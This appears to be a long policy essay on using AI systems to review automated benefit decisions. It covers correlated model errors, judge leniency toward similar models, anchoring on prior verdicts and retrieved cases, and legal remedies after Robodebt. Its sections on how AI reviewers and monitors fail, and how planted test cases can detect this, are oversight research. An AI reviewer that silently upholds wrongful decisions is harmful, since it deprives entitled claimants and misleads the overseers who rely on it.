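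To allow for related errors, let E1 equal 1 when the agency is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E2 do the same for the reviewer. The product E1 × E2 equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the share of shared errors. The covariance of E1 and E2 is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, p1 × p2. The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 with probability p is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

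both wrong = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2)).

Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, the agency's system wrongly refuses 10% of them, and a reviewing AI would also wrongly refuse 10%. The share that both wrongly refuse is then 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ = 0.3, that share is 3.7%, or 370 people.

| Error correlation | Wrongful refusals upheld (of 1,000) | Wrongful refusals corrected | Reviewer's mistakes on the 9,000 people paid | Reviewer's overall accuracy |
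|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 370 | 630 | 630 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 640 | 360 | 360 | 90% |

The reviewer's overall accuracy is the same in all three rows. A higher correlation only moves its mistakes from people the agency paid to people the agency refused, and people who were paid do not appeal. A vendor that tested its tool on a random sample of entitled people could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in every row, although the tool would correct 90% of the wrongful refusals in the first row and 36% in the last. A program that copied the agency's decisions would also be 90% accurate, but it would not correct any wrongful refusals.

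The same result can occur without copying. If one claim in ten depends on a rule that both systems always misread, and neither makes any other mistake, ρ is 1 and the review catches none of the wrongful refusals.

The reviewer's accuracy still matters, because the share of people that both it and the agency get wrong can't exceed the smaller of their error rates. A reviewer that is wrong about only 5% of people can therefore uphold at most 500 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals, and with ρ = 0.3 it would uphold about 246. Halving the correlation to 0.15 while keeping the reviewer's error rate at 10% would have a similar effect, with 235 upheld.

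### How similar different models' mistakes are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a reviewing AI may still repeat the agency's errors even if it comes from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so by chance they would have done so a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

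Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had neither in common. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

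In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group, using a measure that discounts the agreement expected by chance. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised the overlap only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

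Better models can make fewer shared errors in total even if their errors are more correlated. If two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of cases. If each model's error rate falls to 5% while ρ rises to 0.6, both are wrong on only 3.1%. Fewer people are then wrongly refused, but those who are have a worse chance of getting the decision corrected, because the reviewer upholds 62% of the agency's errors instead of 44%.

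Similarity between models also affects how one marks the other's work. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a larger Llama model's 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. Kim and colleagues found that this happens partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A reviewing AI could therefore be too lenient on a refusal written by a similar model.

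Both studies used models that are now old, and they measured how often models agree on the same wrong option, which is not quite the quantity in the formula. When the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", two systems that are both wrong always agree, so what matters is how often they are wrong on the same case. Three studies from 2026 measured that directly.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families (lines of models from one developer) on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is like asking whether a doctor's letter shows that a man cannot cook standing up. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 more recent models on mixed school and exam questions, then on a harder set. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models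 judge whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity.

| Study and task | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relation between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Using a reviewer from a different model family lowers the correlation a little. At a correlation of 0.39, the reviewer in the example would still uphold about 450 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals. None of these studies tested benefit decisions, so the figure for a real agency and tribunal could be higher or lower.

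Gorbett and colleagues found the largest fall in correlation but almost no fall in shared errors. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and two models from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% within a family to 8.9% across families.

The formula shows why. In a comparison limited to families with more than one model, the part due to chance (p1·p2) rose from 4.9% to 5.1%, while the part due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%. These models were wrong about roughly a fifth of the false claims, so they would have been wrong together about 5% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

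At the lower error rates in the benefit example, the same fall in correlation would help more, cutting the wrongful refusals upheld from 424 to 334 if the outside model were just as accurate. If it were wrong on 15% of cases instead of 10%, it would uphold about 430, and the tribunal would gain nothing by switching. In the Gorbett study, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so a tribunal should measure how often its particular pair makes the same mistakes rather than rely on brand.

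Asking many models to vote does not solve the problem either. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula, k/(1+(k−1)ρ), their votes carried as much information as 9/(1+8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

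Chen points out that voting cannot produce the right answer if every model gets a case wrong. All 67 models in a larger pool failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. A tribunal that compared its models only in pairs would still tend to underestimate how often they all fail together.

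### The same file, reasons and past cases

Using a different model for the review does not fix gaps in the material that both systems receive. In the income example, any reviewing AI that receives only the annual total can confirm the demand for 4,000. The reviewing AI must be able to answer "the file does not settle this", because a tool that can only uphold or overturn a decision will have to guess when the file is inconclusive.

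The reviewing AI also needs the right legal text. If the agency's internal guidance wrongly says that averaging is acceptable, and someone gives the AI that guidance instead of the statute, even a careful model will follow it and repeat the error.

Tribunal files also contain the agency's decision and reasons. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier verdict affects a model's own judgment. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that an earlier attempt had received a certain score. The researchers picked that score at random from those below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B's scores barely changed.

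They then used industry classification data that people had labeled correctly. Showing the models a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label. In the scoring test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect, although a warning improved accuracy somewhat on the industry data.

An agency's decision is some evidence of the correct outcome, so a reviewer has reason to give it weight. If the agency is right 90% of the time, leaning towards its view can improve the reviewer's overall accuracy. But it also makes the reviewer worse at finding the 10% of decisions that are wrong, which is the purpose of a review.

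Past decisions can have a similar effect. Some systems look up similar old cases and place them next to the rules before the model decides. Yao, Chen and colleagues tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), using 65 close calls under nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties. They showed the model three near-copies of each request and changed only the recorded outcomes.

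In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases. When it saw three weaker past cases, it never approved the request if they were marked as denied and always did if they were marked as approved. Across all the requests, changing the past outcomes from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points. The effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect from 39 points to 22.

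Yao and colleagues detected no such pull in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. But the facts of the old cases still affected those models, in the opposite direction. All six Claude and GPT models approved requests 13 to 41 points less often when shown strong past cases with no recorded outcome than when shown weak ones. A complaint about having only ten minutes of hot water, for example, seems minor next to one about a flat with no running water. GPT-6.1 Sol matched the human annotators 95% of the time when shown no past cases, and less often when shown any set of cases without recorded outcomes.

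If an agency has wrongly refused a type of claim for years, a reviewing AI that searches the agency's archive for similar cases will find near-copies of the claim, all refused. When Yao and colleagues flipped every outcome in a searchable store of cases, DeepSeek's decisions moved 25 points towards the wrong labels. Cases that were only about the same policy had a much weaker effect than near-copies, but benefit claims on the same form can be very similar. The researchers chose only close calls, so an archive should matter less when a claim is clear. A tribunal could fill the archive with its own rulings instead, though Yao's results on facts suggest that even correct old cases can distort a new decision.

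### The defence of a single system

Scholars call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the idea to law and warns that a shared system can make institutions less robust as a group, even if it is more accurate than any alternative, because they all fail together.

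Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think such warnings go too far. Raghavan helped start the debate in a 2021 paper with Kleinberg. Their main example is hiring, where critics fear that one algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They reply that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety.

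They concede that varied algorithms would help more people if every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, but say this assumes there would be more jobs. Benefits do work this way, since everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to them, so a second, independent review increases the number of entitled people who get paid. Their objection is stronger for research grants, where the budget is fixed and funding one applicant means refusing another.

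A second argument applies more easily here. Hedden and Raghavan say that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one algorithm. Robodebt had a single faulty step, so one correction would have fixed the error for everybody. If ten regional offices had each bought a different system, investigators would have had ten systems to test. This is a good argument for using one well-tested system for first decisions, but it does not support using the same system, or a closely related one, to hear the appeals.

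Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one system can combine several. In a simulation of 1,000 job applicants, a shared score that averaged every firm's own estimate picked better candidates than separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. But the simulation gave each firm's algorithm independent errors, an assumption they criticise in their opponents' models. Kohli's panel shows how little averaging can help language models.

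The objection they find most compelling is that sharing a system makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If the first few recruiters pass over a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing her, and nobody discovers the mistake. An agency has the same problem, because it learns that a refusal was wrong mainly when a reviewer overturns it. If the reviewer repeats the error, the agency records the refusal as upheld, and whoever trains the next model on those records will treat it as correct.

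People make shared errors too. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants and underrate those with foreign accents. Tribunal members accepted averaging in about one in five of the Robodebt cases that the Royal Commission counted. An internal appeals officer with the same training and manual as the first caseworker may be a weaker check than a tribunal member. Human judges also drift towards a number they have just seen, even when it is irrelevant.

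As a rough comparison, ten human annotators in Kohli's data were worth between four and six independent votes, while the nine models were worth about two. This overstates the human advantage, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most people chose. Few benefit appeals get ten human reviewers. The realistic alternative to a reviewing AI is often one busy official, so a fair test would compare how many of the agency's wrongful refusals the AI and the official each catch.

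### Finding and preventing shared errors

The most reliable remedy is to give the reviewer evidence that the agency's system never had. With payslips, even a weak model can detect that the woman earned nothing while she was on benefit. This also works when nobody knows what is wrong with the agency's system, as long as the dispute depends on facts that the claimant can prove.

Checking a decision with a different method helps when the agency misapplied a rule. A program written from the statute will have its own bugs, but they are unlikely to match a language model's misreadings. Fraud scores are harder to check because a second model trained on the same past cases tends to learn the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies whether, and within what limits, developers can train several accurate models on one dataset without all of them failing on the same cases. No training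 method would correct wrong outcomes in the dataset itself, such as Michigan's thousands of false fraud findings.

A reviewing AI can also decide before it sees the agency's decision. It would first receive only the claimant's documents and the law, then compare its result with the agency's. A person would look at any difference. This requires a second run of the model but removes the anchoring that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured, which warnings did not reliably remove. The method suits merits review but not judicial review, where the court has to read the agency's reasons. Hiding the outcome may take some work, because an agency's notes and letters tend to mention it throughout the file.

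Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that works without knowing the correct answers. Each system receives a claim and its opposite, such as "the file shows earnings in June" and "the file shows no earnings in June". If both systems accept both statements, they must share an error. In their tests on yes-or-no answers, this caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check misses consistent errors, such as those of an averaging program, which would mark "the woman earned 1,000 in June" as true and "the woman earned nothing in June" as false.

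A tribunal can directly measure how often the reviewing AI repeats the agency's mistakes by mixing 100 refusals that the tribunal knows to be wrong into the real appeals and counting how many the AI upholds. If it upholds 37, the true rate is probably between 28% and 46%. An overall accuracy figure does not show this rate. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checking each pair of judge and judged model against known answers. Such a test could have exposed the checker in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, which gave high marks to failing exam papers.

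The planted cases should include errors in the agency's evidence and its reading of the law as well as in its arithmetic. They should also look like ordinary files, so that the tool cannot pick them out. But people can only plant errors they know about. If nobody had noticed that averaging was unlawful, the 100 would not have included an averaged debt.

To find unknown errors, people have to recheck a random sample of the refusals that the reviewing AI upholds. Suppose that, besides its 1,000 wrongful refusals, the agency rightly refuses 4,000 people, and that the reviewing AI checks all 5,000 refusals and upholds 90% of the rightful ones. With ρ = 0.3, it upholds 3,970 refusals in total, of which 370, or 9.3%, are wrongful. A sample of 200 upheld refusals would then contain about 19 wrongful ones, compared with about 5 if ρ = 0 and about 30 if ρ = 0.6, so even a sample of this size would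 show whether the review is working.

If each recheck takes five hours, 200 would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's time. That is a lot for a small tribunal, but it is a twentieth of the work of deciding all 3,970 by hand.

Checking the cases in which the models were least certain would find more errors for the same effort. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims on which models agreed by uncertainty, 23% of the most uncertain tenth were shared errors, compared with 10% overall. Their method needs access to a model's internal activity, which a vendor may not allow. It also finds few errors that both systems make confidently, so a tribunal should still draw part of its sample at random.

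Whoever rechecks the sample should also be able to ask claimants for documents such as payslips, because a person who has only the information the two systems used may repeat their mistakes.

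## Burdens of proof, technical experts and public funding

Courts generally presume that an agency's decision is lawful until someone shows otherwise, so claimants and reviewers have to look for the agency's mistakes. Judges and legislatures could change this presumption without new software.

### Making the agency explain

*Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024) suggests that if an agency cannot explain how its system made or helped make a decision, a court may have to presume the decision unlawful and have an official retake it. Sales is more cautious in *AI and Public Law* (2025) and does not repeat the presumption there. If there are signs of a systemic problem, he would require the agency to explain how the system works and what results it produces beyond the claimant's case.

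He bases this on the existing principle that the party who holds the information should have to produce it. In a 2023 appeal from the Bahamas, a campaign group argued that having to provide security for its opponents' legal costs would end its case. It lost the point because it had said nothing about its supporters' money. Judges may also draw unfavourable conclusions when a party fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. In the Bahamas case the principle worked against the group challenging the government, so it helps claimants only when the agency holds the missing information, as it nearly always does with automated decisions.

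English courts have come closest to applying this idea to an algorithm in *Bridges* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition by South Wales Police. The lower court rejected the discrimination argument because there was no evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal held that the police had to find out, themselves or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. It said they still had this duty even though the manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The Equality Act imposes the same duty on benefit agencies, but the duty concerns discrimination and would not cover an averaging error that affects everyone alike.

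English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, which works against claimants. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, trace this rule to an older presumption about mechanical instruments. They think the current presumption is a poor starting point for reviewing government software, and cite the Post Office prosecutions as an example of the harm that deference to computers can do.

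A new burden of proof would make little difference to the woman in the income example at a tribunal, because the agency already has to prove that it overpaid her. It would matter more to someone whose payments stopped because of a fraud score, but that person would still need some sign of a systemic problem, such as an unusual number of successful appeals, before the burden moved. Agencies would also need to know what counts as an explanation. If a court demanded the reason for every weight in a complex model, the rule would effectively ban such models. A more workable standard would require the factors the model uses, its measured error rate and its results for different groups.

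A successful claimant would get a new decision, which might be the same as the old one. The official who makes the new decision should not see the score, since an earlier verdict can sway people as it does language models.

### Suspending the decision

A suspension keeps things as they were until the dispute ends. The hearing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires before a state stops welfare payments has much the same effect. Federal Medicaid rules similarly continue a patient's services if she asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect, unless the hearing officer finds that the only dispute is about law or policy. A patient who argues that the algorithm is unlawful could therefore lose her care sooner than one who disputes a fact.

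Under German law, an objection to a demand for repayment normally suspends the demand, but an objection to a cut in basic income support does not suspend the cut.

Suspending collection of a disputed debt costs an agency little. If the woman appeals against the demand for 4,000 and waits six months for a decision, the agency gets its money six months late if it is right. If it is wrong and there is no suspension, deductions of 200 a month would lose her 1,200 that she never owed. Suspending a benefit cut is more expensive, since the agency may never recover what it pays to people who turn out not to qualify. Medicaid's rules let states reclaim the cost from patients who lose, which may deter some from asking for a suspension. Suspension doesn't help a first-time applicant, who has no payments to preserve. She needs a provisional order, like those German social courts grant in urgent cases.

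### Relief for everyone affected

One claimant's victory does not necessarily help others, as Robodebt showed. Sales notes that England's Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews, has no formal process for jointly examining all cases that involve the same algorithm. He suggests that courts and lawyers identify such cases early and use pilot cases or group litigation.

Whether people must opt in or out of a group action matters most when each claim is small. England's group litigation orders cover only people who join, as 555 did against the Post Office. Australian class actions include everyone in the defined group unless they opt out. Few people would join a lawsuit over a demand for 4,000, so an opt-out action would cover far more of those affected.

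Sales also wants judges to extend the three-month limit for judicial review more readily, because it may take longer to work out how a system operates. The problem with a longer limit is that the system may have made thousands of similar decisions by the time a court rules. Judges have said that they will enforce the law even if chaos follows, but Sales finds it hard to identify a case in which a court expected chaos and still granted relief. In several cases, judges used the consequences for the public as a further reason to refuse relief. Sales suggests orders that give an agency time to repair a useful system instead of scrapping it.

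Such an order would need to stop new errors in the meantime. At Robodebt's pace of about 20,000 debts a week, a six-month grace period would have allowed another 520,000. A court could let the agency keep the system running for other purposes while forbidding it to send or collect demands.

Ruling against a whole system is also legally difficult. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it will clearly lead officials to treat a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully. It rejected a looser test of "unacceptable risk", partly because judges are not equipped to assess the statistics. An averaging program should be unlawful under the stricter test, since it produces wrong results for a definable class of people. A fraud score that wrongly flags one person in ten might be lawful if nobody can tell which people are wrongly flagged.

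### Keeping some decisions away from software

Older doctrines of administrative law restrict automation. When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, she may not simply hand it to someone else. When it gives her discretion, she may not apply a policy so rigidly that she ignores unusual cases. Sales thinks it may therefore be unlawful to automate a discretionary decision with no oversight by the official Parliament chose. He gives "good character" and "danger to the community" as examples of judgments that AI is not well suited to make, at least for now. Software could still flag files for an official to examine.

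Since 2017, Germany's general law on administrative procedure has explicitly allowed agencies to issue fully automated decisions only if other legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Benefits come under a looser provision, which allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, including predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, but it permits automated benefit decisions.

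An agency can easily satisfy these rules on paper by adding an official who approves whatever the software recommends. Officials who do exercise judgment can also introduce errors. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, cites evidence that American judges who were given risk scores released low-risk white defendants more often than black defendants with the same score. A ban on full automation therefore makes most sense for decisions that legally require judgment. For calculations such as the monthly income rule, a correct program is better than an official who may make mistakes when tired.

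### Five ways to supply technical capacity

Each of these rules works better if somebody can tell whether the agency's explanation is true. The table compares the main ways to provide that expertise.

| Source of expertise | Access to the system | Independence | Cost | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert appointed by the court | Whatever the judge orders | High, if the expert has no tie to the vendor | High for each case | The expert, whom both sides can question |
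| Standing public body | Wide, if a statute compels agencies to cooperate | Depends on who appoints and funds it | A yearly budget, spread over many cases | The body, to parliament and the courts |
| Audit disclosed under the duty of candour | Widest, because the agency arranges it | Low, unless an outsider does the audit | The agency pays | The agency, to the court |
| Technical office for claimants | Only what disclosure provides | High in each case, but the government sets the budget | A yearly budget | The office, to its client |
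| Publicly funded tools | Usually none | Depends on who builds them | Low for each use | Often nobody |

English judicial review normally does not use experts, but judges admit them when a claimant alleges a serious technical error in the reasoning, and Sales expects many challenges to automated decisions to qualify. He accepts that this will be slow and expensive. A court can protect commercial secrets by allowing only a named group of people to see the material, as it does in patent cases. It can also direct the parties to agree a statement of how the system works, which could mean that neither side needs an expert on undisputed points.

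Sales has also proposed an "algorithm commission" to which courts could refer cases with possible systemic problems. It would have the technical knowledge to examine specific code, which would relieve judges of the statistical work that the Supreme Court thought unsuitable for them. Unlike an expert in a single case, the commission would also build up experience. But each speech mentions the proposal only in a footnote, which refers readers to his 2020 article. In the speeches, Sales does not settle who would appoint the commissioners or whether a claimant could challenge their findings. A claimant should at least be able to read the findings and question whoever wrote them. Otherwise, tribunals could defer to the commission's approval of a system, as they did to the Ombudsman's report in Robodebt.

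Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would rather use the duty of candour. An agency would have to disclose audits of its system, covering the code, the data and how officials use the results, and technical experts would help the judge interpret them. It is unsettled when the duty begins. In 2022 the High Court proceeded on the basis that it applies before a claim begins, but in 2023 the court said that it usually starts when a judge gives permission for the case to proceed. Sales prefers the earlier date for automated decisions, because a claimant needs the information to get permission.

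Audits have the best access but are the least independent, since a vendor that audits its own product has an interest in the result. There may be no audit at all if the agency never commissioned one. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would also require an impact assessment before an agency uses a system, and would prohibit any system that fails, though they concede that such assessments can turn into box-ticking. Under this rule, agencies and vendors would have to show that their software is lawful before it affects anyone.

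American public defenders, who represent people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer, offer a model for a technical office. The Legal Aid Society in New York, for example, has its own units for DNA and digital forensics. A similar office for benefits cases would employ a few analysts to test systems for any legal-aid lawyer who asked. If the office cost 600,000 a year and examined six systems, each examination would cost 100,000. That is far too much to spend on one demand of 4,000, but it comes to 20 per person if 5,000 people received the same kind of demand. The office would add little in places where agencies can refuse to disclose anything about their systems.

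Publicly funded tools reach the most people at the lowest cost. Inria, France's public computer science institute, developed Catala, the programming language researchers used to rewrite the family benefit rules. An official calculator for claimants could repeat the agency program's misreading of the law, so a university or charity should build it and publish the code. Someone should be responsible for correcting it. A claimant who loses because of a mistake in an expert's report can challenge it on appeal, but one who misses a deadline because a free tool gave her the wrong date may have no remedy.

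### Are courts up to it?

Haim argues that courts and legislatures "lack the capacity, insight, and perspective" to hold agencies to account for AI. Judges see few cases, seldom understand the technology and cannot predict how an agency will react to a ruling. After *Loomis*, a case about a secret risk-scoring tool, Wisconsin courts had to warn judges about the tool's limits, but a later experiment found that such warnings did not change how people used the advice.

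Haim's strongest point is that only people whom the agency turned down will sue. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people and wrongly pays another 1,000. A court might force a change that halves the wrongful refusals but adds 3,000 wrongful payments, and no claimant would tell the court about those payments. Haim therefore puts more trust in an agency's internal rules, such as quality checks and continuous testing. Such rules have sometimes improved accuracy where lawsuits did not, notably in American disability benefits.

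Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, accepts much of this diagnosis but thinks judges will have to manage without strict new laws, which legislatures are unlikely to pass. He proposes adapting ordinary administrative law, which he calls a second-best solution. His most practical suggestion uses the American distinction between binding rules and advice. An algorithm that dictates the outcome, rather than only advising an official, would count as a rule, so the agency would have to publish it and take public comments first. The Arkansas home-care clients won on similar grounds. However, each change to the algorithm could require another round of comments, which would discourage an agency from correcting its mistakes.

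Engstrom also considers letting courts review an agency's choice of whom to investigate, a kind of review that American law mostly prevents. An algorithm leaves patterns and error rates that a court could examine, unlike the scattered choices of individual staff. Another idea is for courts to give more weight to the decisions of agencies that follow good testing practice, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that would have made this easiest. Engstrom warns that if the law burdens only automated decisions, agencies may stick with worse manual ones.

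English cases support the view that ordinary law can do a good deal. In *Johnson* (2020), workers challenged the way Universal Credit counted wages by the month in which they arrived. If payday fell on a weekend and the employer paid early, two salaries could land in one month. Under the rule in the income example, someone who earns 800 a month normally loses 300 of benefit each month, or 600 over two months, but she loses 1,100 if both salaries arrive in the first month. The government argued that this method was necessary for automating millions of awards, but the Court of Appeal held it irrational. Sales takes this as a sign that judges will not put an algorithm's efficiency above individual claimants. In 2021 the same court refused to extend the reasoning to workers paid every four weeks, who lost out under the monthly system in a different way.

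*Johnson* was easy in one respect, because the rule was public and anyone with two payslips could see its effect. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards argue that judges' usual problem is a lack of information, and that many can learn a technical subject if they get it. Robodebt fits their view, since tribunal members understood the error in 2017. It also counts against relying on internal rules alone, because officials kept using averaging despite legal advice against it. Haim lists resistance and misaligned incentives among the obstacles to internal governance, and he gives outside law a role in requiring transparency and oversight. On this evidence, courts can judge a method once they can see it, but they are badly placed to monitor error rates across a whole programme.

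### Building systems that people can challenge

The January 2024 workshop behind *Challenging the Machine* tried to solve the problem earlier, when agencies design and buy their systems. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call for binding federal standards. They say agencies should tell the public before deciding to automate, so that people can object before a fault harms anyone. Agencies should also test the ways of challenging a decision on real cases, without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old system.

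The recommendations also call for an "off-ramp", so that an agency can stop using a system that turns out to be too hard to contest. This is difficult once the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, so the plan would have to include keeping some of them. Contracts should require vendors to make their systems contestable and prevent them from using trade secrets to block a challenge. The federal government could impose the same conditions on states that run federally funded programmes, including Medicaid and unemployment insurance. The administrative law judges who hear appeals would get training in the risks of automation.

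Landau and colleagues built their proposal on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Guidance from the White House budget office that April still tells federal agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when AI has a serious effect on people. It does not give claimants the access to methods, code and data that workshop participants thought some challenges would need.

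### Australia after Robodebt

In 2023, the Royal Commission on Robodebt called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, it also wanted a new or expanded body with power to "monitor and audit" automated decisions for their technical quality, fairness and ease of use. This body would be a standing examiner much like the one Sales has in mind, but it would not need to wait for a court to refer a case.

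The government accepted that it should consider a framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. It drew more than 40 written submissions, and officials spoke to 46 people and organisations. In August 2025 the department said it would use the results to inform the reform, but it published no draft law. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government again announced a framework, to be led by the Attorney-General, as one of its AI safety priorities.

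Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a right to fast review, and ensure that humans oversee high-risk decisions and can override them. The override responds to the aged-care tool, whose results assessors could not replace. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations and that automation is spreading to disability support.

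The government is unlikely to support it, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). A spokesperson for the Attorney-General said in September that consultations on the government's own framework were continuing. More than three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions.

Australia has moved further on investigation. A bill announced by Mark Dreyfus, then Attorney-General, gave Ombudsman investigators access to agencies' computer systems and made it an offence to withhold reasonable help, with an exception for unacceptable security risks. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* puts the funding for the Ombudsman's complaints team at 2.3 million Australian dollars over four years, then 700,000 a year. The yearly sum is about 0.03% of what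 Robodebt cost the government, and the team it funds handles complaints rather than auditing algorithms.

For now, federal agencies have guidance in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability*, which says they should tell people when AI materially influenced a significant decision and how to challenge it, and should have someone who can answer a tribunal's questions about what the system did. Like Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the guidance covers only AI, so an averaging program could fall outside it.
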